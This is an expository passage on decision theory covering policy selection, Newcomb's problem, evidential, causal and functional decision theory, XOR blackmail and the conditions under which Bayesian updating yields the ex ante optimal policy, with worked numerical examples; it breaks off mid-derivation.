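# Policy selection in decision theory: fixed points, counterfactual conditioning and when evidence should be ignored

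## Actions, policies and updating

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anyone or anything that makes choices, should choose when it is unsure what each option will bring. In the familiar procedure, the agent learns something, revises its probabilities and picks the action that now looks best. Alternatively, the agent can choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for each observation it might make, and follow that policy whatever it observes. The choice of procedure makes no difference in most everyday problems, but it matters when something outside the agent reacts to the policy as a whole. For example, a predictor may act on a forecast of what the agent would do, a blackmailer may pick only victims who would pay, or a copy of the agent may reason its way to the same choices. In such cases the best policy can require an action that looks wrong to the agent once it has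 seen the evidence, and philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should then do.

### The basic terms

A state is a way the world might be in some respect the agent is unsure of, such as a patient having a disease. An action and a state together produce an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number measuring how good it is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

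Before learning anything, the agent has a prior, which assigns a probability to each state. An observation is evidence the agent receives before acting. To condition on an observation, the agent drops every possibility that the observation rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior. Updating means conditioning on the observation and then choosing the action with the highest expected utility under the posterior.

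Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, define a policy, which they call a "decision rule", as a function from observations to probability distributions over actions. In their medical example, the observations are symptoms, the states are diseases and the actions are treatments. A policy may be randomized ("after this symptom, treat with probability one half") or deterministic, with one action for each observation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use "policy selection" to mean choosing among such rules instead of among single actions.

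A policy's ex ante value is its expected utility under the prior, before any observation. A policy is ex ante optimal if no other policy has a higher ex ante value.

### A test with two results

Allenbrand (2026) illustrates all these quantities with one case in *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for deciding which laboratory tests to order. A 71-year-old arrives in an emergency department with suspected pneumonia, and the doctor must either start antimicrobial treatment or observe the patient. The prior probability of bacterial sepsis is 0.30. A blood test for procalcitonin is positive in 77% of patients with sepsis and negative in 79% of patients without it. Treating a patient with sepsis has utility 100, and treating one without it has utility 45, since the treatment does some harm and no good. Observing has utility 0 if the patient has sepsis and 100 if not. Allenbrand offers the utilities as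 illustrations, not clinical guidance.

Two possible results and two possible actions make four deterministic policies. To value them, start with the prior probability of each combination of patient and result. Sepsis with a positive test has probability 0.30 × 0.77 = 0.231, and sepsis with a negative test 0.069. No sepsis with a positive test has probability 0.147, and no sepsis with a negative test 0.553. The policy of treating only after a positive result is then worth

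0.231 × 100 + 0.147 × 45 + 0.069 × 0 + 0.553 × 100 = 85.0.

The same calculation gives the table's values for the other policies. The table omits the 3 units that Allenbrand subtracts for the cost and delay of the test.

| Policy | After a positive result | After a negative result | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat | treat | treat | 61.5 |
| Treat only if positive | treat | observe | 85.0 |
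| Treat only if negative | observe | treat | 46.5 |
| Always observe | observe | observe | 70.0 |

Suppose the doctor makes no plan, waits for the result and updates. A positive result raises the probability of sepsis from 0.30 to 0.611. Treating then has expected utility 78.6 and observing 38.9, so the doctor treats. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.111. Treating then has expected utility 51.1 and observing 88.9, so the doctor observes. Updating therefore leads to the policy that ranked highest ex ante.

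This is because each ex ante value in the table is the sum of one contribution for a positive result and one for a negative result. After a positive result, treating contributes 29.7 and observing contributes 14.7. After a negative result, treating contributes 31.8 and observing contributes 55.3. The best policy therefore takes the larger contribution in each case. Dividing 29.7 and 14.7 by 0.378, the probability of a positive result, gives the posterior expected utilities, 78.6 and 38.9. Since both are divided by the same number, their order doesn't change. Randomising would not help, because it only averages the contributions.

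Grünwald and Halpern note that for an agent with a single probability distribution, the plan that is best beforehand cannot conflict with the choice that is best afterwards. Their setting is like the doctor's in that the result depends only on the disease and the treatment. The doctor's policy does not affect who has the disease or what the test shows, and what the doctor would have done after a negative result has no effect on a patient who tests positive. Without this kind of separation, the sum might not split by observation, and the argument for updating would no longer hold. A later section gives the exact conditions.

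### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem in which something else tracks the agent's choice, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, putting the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

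| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Read down either column and two-boxing is better by $1,000. Yet one-boxers mostly leave with a million and two-boxers mostly leave with a thousand.

Comparing actions column by column can lead to badly wrong conclusions. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would rather not have studied, and that she therefore should not study. She ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing. Suppose that chance is 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not, and that passing and failing have utilities 1 and −8 if she studies, and 5 and −2 if she does not. Studying then has expected utility 0.1 and not studying −0.6. The probability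 of a state must therefore be allowed to vary with the action. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which kind of variation counts.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability: how likely the state is, given that the agent takes this action. Causal decision theory (CDT) lets the action shift the probabilities only of things that the action can causally affect. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both in one notation. Let K stand for the factors that the action A has no causal influence on, C for the factors that it does influence, and u for utility. The two expected utilities are

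EDT: V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) Σ_C P(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_C P(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

and the only difference is P(K | A) in one against P(K) in the other. Passing an exam belongs to C, so on either formula the student should study. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, has a more compact version. An EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a. A CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the average utility there would be if an outside intervention set the action to a.

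In Newcomb's problem K is the content of the opaque box, since the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, runs the numbers for a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. By the EDT formula,

one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

so EDT favours one-boxing. It does so for any accuracy above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Whatever q is, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, and the predictor's accuracy does not enter into it. There are several versions of the causal formula. Some use the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I took one box, the predictor would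 have forecast one-boxing", while others build the causal facts into the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats them as giving the same answer here.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a good argument for two-boxing. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice will pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or holds the million, so the agent knows what a fully informed adviser would say even without having one. To the objection that one-boxers end up richer, two-boxers reply that people in business class are also richer than people in economy, but buying the ticket didn't make them richer. On the other side, Isaacs and Levinstein (who reject EDT for other reasons) grant that its formula has a natural reading. Someone asking how well things would go if they did A wants to consider only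 the worlds in which they do A, and the probability of K in those worlds is P(K | A). Neal, who defends CDT, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

The 90% in the EDT calculation has to be the agent's own probability, given everything the agent knows, and not just the predictor's record with the general public. In a story Neal discusses, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and she is. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before she decides that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so on both formulas she should take the extra $1,000.

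### Policies that the world responds to

The agent in Newcomb's problem makes only one possible observation, two boxes with one of them closed, so a policy there is just an action or a probability of taking it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask what the agent would have wanted to commit to before ending up in front of the boxes. Their answer is one-boxing. To see the dependence in numbers, borrow their way of modelling an imperfect predictor. Suppose that with probability 0.8 the predictor runs a simulation of the agent and goes by what the simulated agent does, and that otherwise the predictor tosses a fair coin. If the agent's policy is to one-box with probability p, the opaque box contains the million with probability

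F(p) = 0.8p + 0.1.

An agent who is certain to one-box finds the million with probability 0.9, and one who is certain to two-box finds it with probability 0.1, as with Neal's predictor. The dependence function F takes the agent's policy as input and returns the behaviour of something that responds to it. Here the policy is the probability p of one-boxing, and F(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p is the probability that the million is there. The policy's ex ante value is $1,000,000 × F(p) + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $101,000 + $799,000 × p, so the best policy is p = 1.

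The response need not be nearly this strong. Sjölander compares a world where everyone follows EDT with one where everyone follows CDT. With the usual prizes, EDT does better if switching from CDT to EDT lowers the probability of a two-boxing forecast by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the switch doesn't affect the forecast, CDT does better.

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Fixed points come up whenever beliefs or policies feed back on themselves. The only fixed point of F is 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. Other inputs change, so F(0.9) = 0.82 and F(0.82) = 0.756. F could also describe a public forecast, where p is the announced probability of an event and F(p) is the real probability once people have reacted to the announcement. A forecaster who announces 0.9 will be wrong, because the announcement brings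 the probability to 0.82. Only an announcement of 0.5 is accurate. Other functions have several fixed points (squaring leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged), and some have none. A fixed point is not necessarily a good policy. In Newcomb's problem with this predictor, one-boxing with probability 0.5 has an ex ante value of $500,500, compared with $900,000 for one-boxing with certainty.

Once the world can respond to a policy, three questions arise that did not arise for the doctor. The first is how to value a policy, because an agent who supposes that it follows a different policy must decide whether to suppose that the predictor's forecast is different too. The second is which policies are stable, so that an agent who is sure of following one has no reason to depart from it. The third is when evidence should not guide the choice. A predictor can react to what the agent would do after seeing some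 evidence, even if the agent never sees it, so the action that is best under the posterior may belong to a policy that does badly under the prior.

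## How a policy gets its value

To value a policy, the agent supposes that it follows the policy, works out how everything that responds to the policy would then behave, and averages the utilities of the possible outcomes. Most of the disagreement is about what responds to the policy and how, and the arithmetic is easy once the agent knows this.

### The calculation

Cooper and colleagues put the calculation in general form. The world passes through a series of states until it reaches a terminal state, which has some utility for the agent. At each earlier state, a "dependant" takes an action that fixes the probability of each possible next state. Dependants are so called because what they do may depend on the agent's policy. Predictors, twins and blackmailers can all be dependants.

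Write π for the agent's policy, and suppose for now that the agent can make only one observation, so that π is just a probability for each action. The dependence function F has one component for each dependant, and dependant j follows the policy Fⱼ(π). If a component returns π unchanged, that dependant behaves exactly as the agent's policy prescribes, which is how the agent's own choice enters the calculation. The steps are then:

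1. Suppose that the agent follows π.
2. Apply F to get the policy of every dependant.
3. Take a starting state, with its prior probability.
4. Let the dependant at that state act on its policy, move to the next state, and repeat until a terminal state comes up.
5. Multiply the probability of each possible path by the utility at its end, and add up the results.

In symbols, with h for a path and u(h) for the utility at its end, the ex ante value is

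V(π) = Σ_h P(h | F(π)) u(h).

Take a Newcomb predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor acts first, then the agent, and the two deterministic policies are worth

one box: 0.75 × $1,000,000 + 0.25 × $0 = $750,000

both boxes: 0.25 × $1,001,000 + 0.75 × $1,000 = $251,000

F is a straight line here, as it was for the 90% predictor, so a randomised policy is worth something in between.

F doesn't have to be a straight line. Cooper and colleagues describe two bank robbers, Dorothea and her twin Theodora, who each choose whether to stay silent ("cooperate") or testify against the other ("defect"). Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and faces the choice twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets utility 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. The twins reason alike, but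 Theodora is the more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Working through the steps gives Dorothea's policy the value 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

| Dorothea cooperates with probability | Theodora cooperates, at each awakening, with probability | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 |
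| 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

Always cooperating and always defecting are each worth 25/12, but the best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time. The doctor in the pneumonia case could gain nothing by randomising, because a random policy was worth the average of the deterministic ones. Dorothea can gain by randomising because Theodora's behaviour depends nonlinearly on Dorothea's probability of cooperating, p. Near p = 1, Theodora's behaviour hardly changes, so Dorothea can defect occasionally with almost no penalty.

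When the agent might make several observations, π gives a distribution over actions for each of them, and F takes the whole list of distributions as input. In an ordinary problem, each component of F uses only the entry for the observation made at that point. A predictor's component can instead use an entry for an observation that the agent never makes.

### Three ways to suppose a policy

The calculation takes F as given, and people who agree on every physical fact about a problem may still specify F differently. Cooper and colleagues specify it evidentially, so Fⱼ(π) is what the agent expects dependant j to do given that the agent follows π, whatever explains the link. The value of a policy is then the conditional expectation E(u | policy = π).

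On the causal reading, a policy's value depends only on what the policy causes. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* develops this reading as policy-based causal decision theory. Barnett starts from a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An intervention, written "do", sets one node to a chosen value and recomputes only the nodes downstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's policy to the agent's act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the box. A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which doesn't change the contents of the box, and so takes both boxes. Barnett's agent uses the same graph but intervenes on the policy, which changes the prediction and therefore the contents, and so takes one box. The value of a policy π is E(u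 | do(policy = π)).

A defender of CDT may say that nobody standing in front of the boxes can still choose what kind of agent to have been. Barnett replies that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each a decision problem and an action, so anyone free to choose the action is free to choose between the policies that contain it. This is true of the policy as an abstract rule, but it doesn't show that the agent has any control over the physical thing the predictor examined last week. The node must represent something physical for arrows to run from it.

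Barnett proposes that the policy node stands for the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. Without some such limit, the node in a deterministic universe could be the universe's initial state, and the agent would treat all of history as its own choice. The definition has odd consequences for twins. Suppose a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two graduate students each build an agent that runs it. The whiteboard is then the policy node for both agents, and each should cooperate with the other in a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to build identical agents. Each agent's policy node is now its own student's design, and neither design causes the other. Under Barnett's proposal, each agent should therefore defect,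 even though its twin is certain to make the same choice.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) would treat the two pairs of twins alike. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) thinks of its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, and no signal has to pass between them. In their terms, two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. An FDT agent lets everything that depends on the function change with the supposed output and holds the rest fixed. The formula is E(u | do(output = π)), where "do" now acts on a logical variable instead of a physical one.

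All three readings favour one-boxing when the predictor models the agent, but they differ on correlations that have some other source. The usual example is an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An agent who conditions on being the kind of person who smokes assigns a higher probability to having the lesion, and so refrains. Barnett's agent smokes, because the lesion is not downstream of its policy. The FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision.

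| Reading | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Twins built alike by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, on policies | one box | refrain | cooperate |
| Causal, on policies | one box | smoke | defect |
| Functional | one box | smoke | cooperate |

The lesion column is weaker evidence against the evidential reading than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the case badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion, and the puzzle works only if the agent is ignorant of its own desires. The case is also awkward for Barnett, because the lesion helps shape the agent's policy, and Barnett admits that the line between what influences a policy and what is part of it looks "worryingly arbitrary".

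### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein give a cleaner test. An agent with large investments assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message explaining the whole arrangement and asking for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: there is no scandal and the agent would pay on getting the message, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with termites and call it XOR blackmail, after the logical "exclusive or".

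Once the message has arrived, an EDT agent pays because it conditions on its act. If it pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million.

Now suppose the agent conditions on a whole policy before any message arrives. The probability of the scandal is 0.4% under either policy, because the agent's disposition to pay is not evidence about the scandal until a message arrives.

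| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | message arrives, loses $100m | no message, loses $150m | −$100.2m |
| Refuse if asked | no message, loses nothing | message arrives, loses $150m | −$0.6m |

Refusing is better by $99.6 million, and the exact prior hardly matters. In the termite version, the damage is $1,000,000 and the demand is $1,000. If t is the prior probability of termites, refusing is better by (1 − t) × $1,000.

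Both calculations use ordinary conditional probability. After the message arrives, the agent compares the top left cell of the table with the bottom right one. Before it arrives, the agent compares the two rows. An agent that has read the message can't get the second answer just by evaluating policies instead of acts. It must also leave the message out of what it conditions on. If it conditions on both the message and "I have the policy of paying", it again compares −$100 million with −$150 million.

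CDT agents refuse even after reading the message, because paying cannot affect whether there was a scandal. FDT agents refuse because a different output would change whether the message comes but not whether there was a scandal.

A defender of EDT can point out that, among agents who get the message, those who pay lose $100 million each and those who refuse lose $150 million. But in a thousand such cases, agents who pay would get about 996 messages and agents who refuse would get about four, so looking only at the recipients misses most of what the policy of paying costs. The defender may also ask why an agent should treat the prediction as varying with its choice but not the scandal, given that both lie in the past. Barnett answers that the prediction is an effect of what kind of agent one is, and the scandal (or the termites) is not. An EDT agent who values policies by the prior doesn't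 need this answer, because its policy and the scandal were never correlated in its prior.

### From which moment?

"Before any observation" could mean last week, the day the agent was born, or earlier still. The choice of time often makes no difference under the evidential reading, but it can change the best policy under the causal reading, as Cooper and colleagues show with a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice from its DNA at birth. At any time after birth, a commitment to one-box cannot change the forecast, so the best policy under the causal reading is to take both boxes. Evaluated from before birth, the best policy is to take one box, if the agent imagines that it could intervene on its own genes. Conditioning on the policy favours one-boxing from either time. Cooper and colleagues use the evidential value, and note that it matches the causal value evaluated from a time early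 enough for all the dependence to be causal.

Barnett's definition places the policy node at a particular moment, but that moment may be unclear here. If DNA implements the agent's decision procedure, the node is at conception and the agent should take one box. If the DNA only helps produce a brain that later implements the procedure, the forecast is not downstream of the node and the agent should take both boxes. The second description seems more natural, and it makes the gene much like the smoking lesion.

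Barnett disagrees with Soares and Fallenstein about a similar case. A researcher copies an agent's source code and may then release a virus that costs the agent $150 unless it pays $100. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent would pay. After the copying, the agent can rewrite itself so that it never pays. A CDT agent believes that rewriting itself cannot change the probability q that the virus is released, so it expects to lose $150q if it rewrites itself and $100q if it doesn't. It therefore leaves itself unchanged, and the researcher, who can foresee this, releases the virus. According to Barnett, Soares and Fallenstein think that a causal agent choosing among policies would make the same mistake. Barnett replies that the policy node is the original source code, which the researcher copied, so the agent's policy does causally influence the researcher.

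An older tradition judges a policy from the moment the agent adopts it. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), called an agent "resolute" if it settles on the best plan and then carries it out, even where a fresh choice would go the other way. For example, a farmer who needs help with this week's harvest might promise to help a neighbour next week in return. By then, the farmer will have nothing more to gain. A farmer who will reconsider at that point cannot sincerely make the promise and so gets no help, while a resolute farmer makes the promise and keeps it. David Gauthier defended a related view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986): if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. He later added the condition that carrying out the plan must still leave the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Keeping the farmer's promise meets this condition,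 but carrying out a threat that has failed to deter anyone does not.

Resolute choice needs a plan for the agent to be resolute about. It gives no direct guidance to someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already on the table. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, published in 2010, drops the need for an actual plan. The agent should act as it would have bound itself to act if it had had the opportunity. Meacham considers strategies that assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face, and values them by the agent's initial credences, meaning the probabilities it ought to have with no evidence at all. As Barnett writes the formula, the value of a strategy π is

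Σᵢ P(Iᵢ) Σ_o Iᵢ(o : π) u(o),

where the Iᵢ are the initial credence functions that the agent might have had, P(Iᵢ) is its present probability for each, and o ranges over outcomes. The colon is deliberately neutral between the evidential and the causal ways of supposing π, so cohesive decision theory settles the moment and leaves the reading open.

Barnett objects that Newcomb's problem requires the agent to take an earlier position in time, but not to discard everything it has learned. It is also hard to say what anyone's probabilities would be with no evidence. However, Barnett's agent must also ignore some of its evidence, namely whatever it observes between the policy node and the act.

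A policy judged from an earlier moment may also include steps that the agent has already failed to take. Barnett gives the example of a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550, with $100 off for people who preregistered last year. The best plan was to preregister and then sign up, for a gain of $50, but signing up without having preregistered loses $50. Someone who now assigns probability r to having preregistered should therefore expect $50r − $50(1 − r) = $100r − $50 from signing up, and should do so only if r is at least one half. Barnett's solution is to limit the policy to the present decision whenever the agent is really unsure what it did before. This gives the sensible answer, but someone must decide what belongs to a policy before the calculation can start.

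### Can the suppositions be made good?

FDT has a difficulty that the other two readings avoid. If a procedure outputs "one box" on some input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so an agent who asks what would happen if it output "both boxes" is supposing something impossible. In the blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, observes that when mathematicians suppose a falsehood in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if the procedure output "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million.

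Schwarz adds two narrower worries. First, an agent who supposes the falsehood presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false. The agent's revised degrees of belief would then break the laws of probability. Second, it is unclear whether an agent who supposes a different output for one decision problem may hold fixed its outputs for all the others. If not, it could choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

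Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. In their formula, the agent simply receives a graph of what depends on what. They regard the gap as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some unsettled conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This reply works better for an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do than for one already nearly sure of its output, as Yudkowsky and Soares say an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem would be. A later section discusses one proposal, which is to condition from an early state of computation, when the output is still uncertain.

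Schwarz suggests a simpler solution, in which the agent supposes "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Such agents are possible, so the supposition leads to no contradiction. This is very close to what Barnett's agent supposes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines running a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, so the agent must still imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved differently. But if the agent's policy is a physical cause of the prediction, a different policy would have led to a different prediction, and the agent doesn't have to imagine an impossible output. The problem remains only for links without a common cause, such as the one between the twins who are alike by chance.

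A policy's value can depend heavily on how much else changes when we suppose that an agent follows it. In a case of Schwarz's, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, and he believes that his father followed FDT when he faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. So he has children and is miserable. If he had supposed only that he himself was the kind of agent who stays childless, he would have treated his father's choice as fixed and remained childless. One reader objected that the story is inconsistent, since each father needs a father who reasoned the same way and the chain must start somewhere. Schwarz replied that he never meant the link between father and son to be perfect, and that FDT agents do worse in this case even on average.

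Abram Demski, who researches idealised agents, holds that no single set of counterfactuals is correct. If he is right, nobody should expect a proof that one of the three readings gives the true F. An agent would bring a dependence function to a problem much as it brings a prior, and two agents could disagree about the best policy without either having made a mistake. One could still criticise a particular choice of F, as one can criticise a strange prior. But Demski's view would weaken any claim that the facts of Newcomb's problem alone require one-boxing.

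Schwarz also makes an objection that applies to every reading. Suppose an agent could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing like this will happen again. FDT agents refuse, because agents who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", Schwarz objects, since the demand has already come. Schwarz grants that an engineer might do well to build an agent that refuses, but denies that this makes refusing the right choice for someone already facing the blackmailer. Schwarz says that neither side has an argument from premises the other accepts. Ex ante value determines which policy the agent would have wanted, but not whether it should still act on that policy.

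### Is the dependence real?

Neal objects on different grounds, arguing that Newcomb's problem seems to call for one-boxing only while nobody says how the predictor works. A feasible predictor might sort people into categories by birthplace, height, whether they have taken a philosophy course and so on. It could find out how often each category takes one box by running trial sessions with faked evidence of its accuracy. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category where 55% do. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, it will be right about 77% of the people who take one box and 77% of those who take two.

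The predictor's accuracy is far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing. A participant who knows the accuracy but not her category, and who conditions on her choice, expects $770,000 from one box and $231,000 from both. But her decision can't change where she was born or how tall she is, so F is flat on the causal reading. The box holds the million with probability 0.8 × 0.139 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.311, whatever her policy. One-boxing is worth about $311,000 and two-boxing $1,000 more. FDT seems to give the same answer, since a table of heights and birthplaces does not compute her decision. If she learns her category and the predictor's odds for it, she is in the same position as the philosophy student in Neal's story, so an EDT agent takes both boxes too.

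Neal is persuasive about this predictor, and the example shows that a good track record alone doesn't establish that a predictor responds to one's policy. But policies may still matter with other predictors. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If functionalism is right, and a mind depends on the right processes regardless of what carries them out, the participant could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box, so even a CDT agent should take one box. (A later section discusses Cooper and colleagues' question of how widely such self-locating beliefs can recover the ex ante optimal policy.) Barnett's agent would agree with Neal about both predictors, because its policy affects a simulation but not a category.

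## When following the evidence gives the best policy

The doctor who updated on the blood test arrived at the best of the four policies, and this result depends little on the particular numbers. Updating gives the ex ante optimal policy in any problem that meets two conditions, either of which can fail when the world responds to the policy.

### The separability condition

Write π(o) for what the policy π prescribes after observation o. Grouping a policy's possible outcomes by observation turns its ex ante value into a sum with one term for each observation:

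V(π) = Σ_o P(o | π) × E(u | o, π)

Here P(o | π) is the probability of observing o if the agent follows π, and E(u | o, π) is the expected utility once it has observed o. The formula holds for every policy in every problem. But in general both factors depend on the whole of π, so changing what the agent would do after one observation could alter every term in the sum.

Now suppose that two things hold:

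1. The policy doesn't affect what the agent observes, so P(o | π) is the same number P(o) for every policy.
2. The expected utility after o depends only on what the agent does after o, so E(u | o, π) is a function v(o, π(o)) of that action alone.

The value is then

V(π) = Σ_o P(o) × v(o, π(o)).

Each entry of the policy now appears in exactly one term, so the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. Since P(o) is a positive constant, the best entry for o is the action a with the highest v(o, a). This is also the action an updating agent chooses when it sees o, because v(o, a) is the expected utility of a under the posterior. Planning and updating therefore lead to the same policy. We call a problem separable if it meets both conditions.

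Newcomb's problem is separable because the agent can make only one observation, so that observation has probability one and there is no other observation for the agent's action to affect. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about how to calculate v, and they would disagree even if nobody updated on anything. The result requires the agent to calculate v the same way before and after observing. An agent that plans by intervening on its policy and then acts by intervening on its act may abandon its plan even in a separable problem, because it has switched from one kind of supposition to another.

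Economists derive Bayesian updating from conditions on preferences. Suppose two plans pay the same if some event A does not occur. An agent is dynamically consistent if, whenever it prefers one of these plans beforehand, it still prefers that plan after learning that A has occurred. Consequentialism requires that, once A has occurred, the agent cares only about what the plans pay given A. *Conservative Updating* (2021) cites Paolo Ghirardato's well-known result that, for agents who maximise expected utility before and after learning, the two requirements together are equivalent to Bayesian updating. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a closely related result as the standard justification for Bayesian updating in economics.

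Updaters don't always carry out the plan they liked best. Dynamic consistency in the economists' sense compares only plans with the same payoffs outside A. If what the agent does after A changes its payoff elsewhere, two policies that differ only in their entry for A also have different payoffs outside A, so the requirement doesn't apply to them. An agent can therefore meet both requirements and still want to drop its favourite policy once A has occurred. Writers on policy selection often use "dynamic consistency" more broadly, to mean that an agent's later choices always agree with its earlier ranking of policies. Updaters can lack this broader property when a problem isn't separable.

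### When the policy changes what the agent sees

Suppose a shop can settle a dubious complaint for $20 or contest it for $50. Once a complaint has arrived, settling is $30 cheaper, so an owner who updates on its arrival will settle. But the shop displays its policy by the door, and customers with dubious complaints read it.

| Policy | Probability of a complaint | Cost of a complaint | Ex ante value |
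|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 0.5 | $20 | −$10 |
| Contest | 0.1 | $50 | −$5 |

Contesting is the better policy, although it is the worse response to every complaint the shop receives. The updating owner considers only the cost of a complaint, because once a complaint has arrived, its probability is 1.

More generally, let w be the agent's expected utility if the observation doesn't come. If some response to the observation is worth v, and a policy containing that response brings the observation about with probability q, the policy is worth w + q(v − w). When the observation is bad news (v below w), the agent can gain by making a bad situation worse, provided that this makes it rare enough. Refusing blackmail is the usual example. When the observation is good news, the agent can gain by giving up part of the benefit to make the situation more likely. Suppose a loan is worth 30 to a borrower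 who never repays and 20 to one who does. If a lender lends to 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, a policy of repaying is worth 18 and a policy of defaulting is worth 3.

In the extreme case, a policy of contesting complaints would put an end to them. The owner would then never contest anything, yet the whole benefit would come from the entry "contest". Counterfactual conditioning can value such an entry because it supposes that the agent follows the policy everywhere, including in situations that never arise. Updating gives no guidance here, since an agent cannot condition on an event it gives probability zero. The economists' requirement of dynamic consistency has the same gap. *Inertial Updating* (2023) points out that the requirement places no restriction on beliefs after events of probability zero, and calls this a major drawback of the standard model.

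### When an action pays off under another observation

The second condition can fail even if the policy has no effect on what the agent observes. Suppose the agent and a neighbour each own a barn. This year the agent's barn will burn down with probability 0.05 and the neighbour's with probability 0.2, and they will not both burn. The agent would lose 3 units of utility by helping the neighbour rebuild, and would gain 20 from the neighbour's help. The neighbour judges people well, and would help with probability 0.9 if the agent is someone who would have helped had the neighbour's barn burned instead, and with probability 0.2 if not.

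Let A be the observation that the agent's barn has burned, and B the observation that the neighbour's barn has burned. Being willing to help under B raises the agent's expected utility under A by (0.9 − 0.2) × 20 = 14.

Write c for the cost that the agent accepts under B and k for the gain in expected utility that this produces under A. Compare two policies that are alike except that one accepts the cost. All the terms in their ex ante values cancel except those for A and B, which leaves

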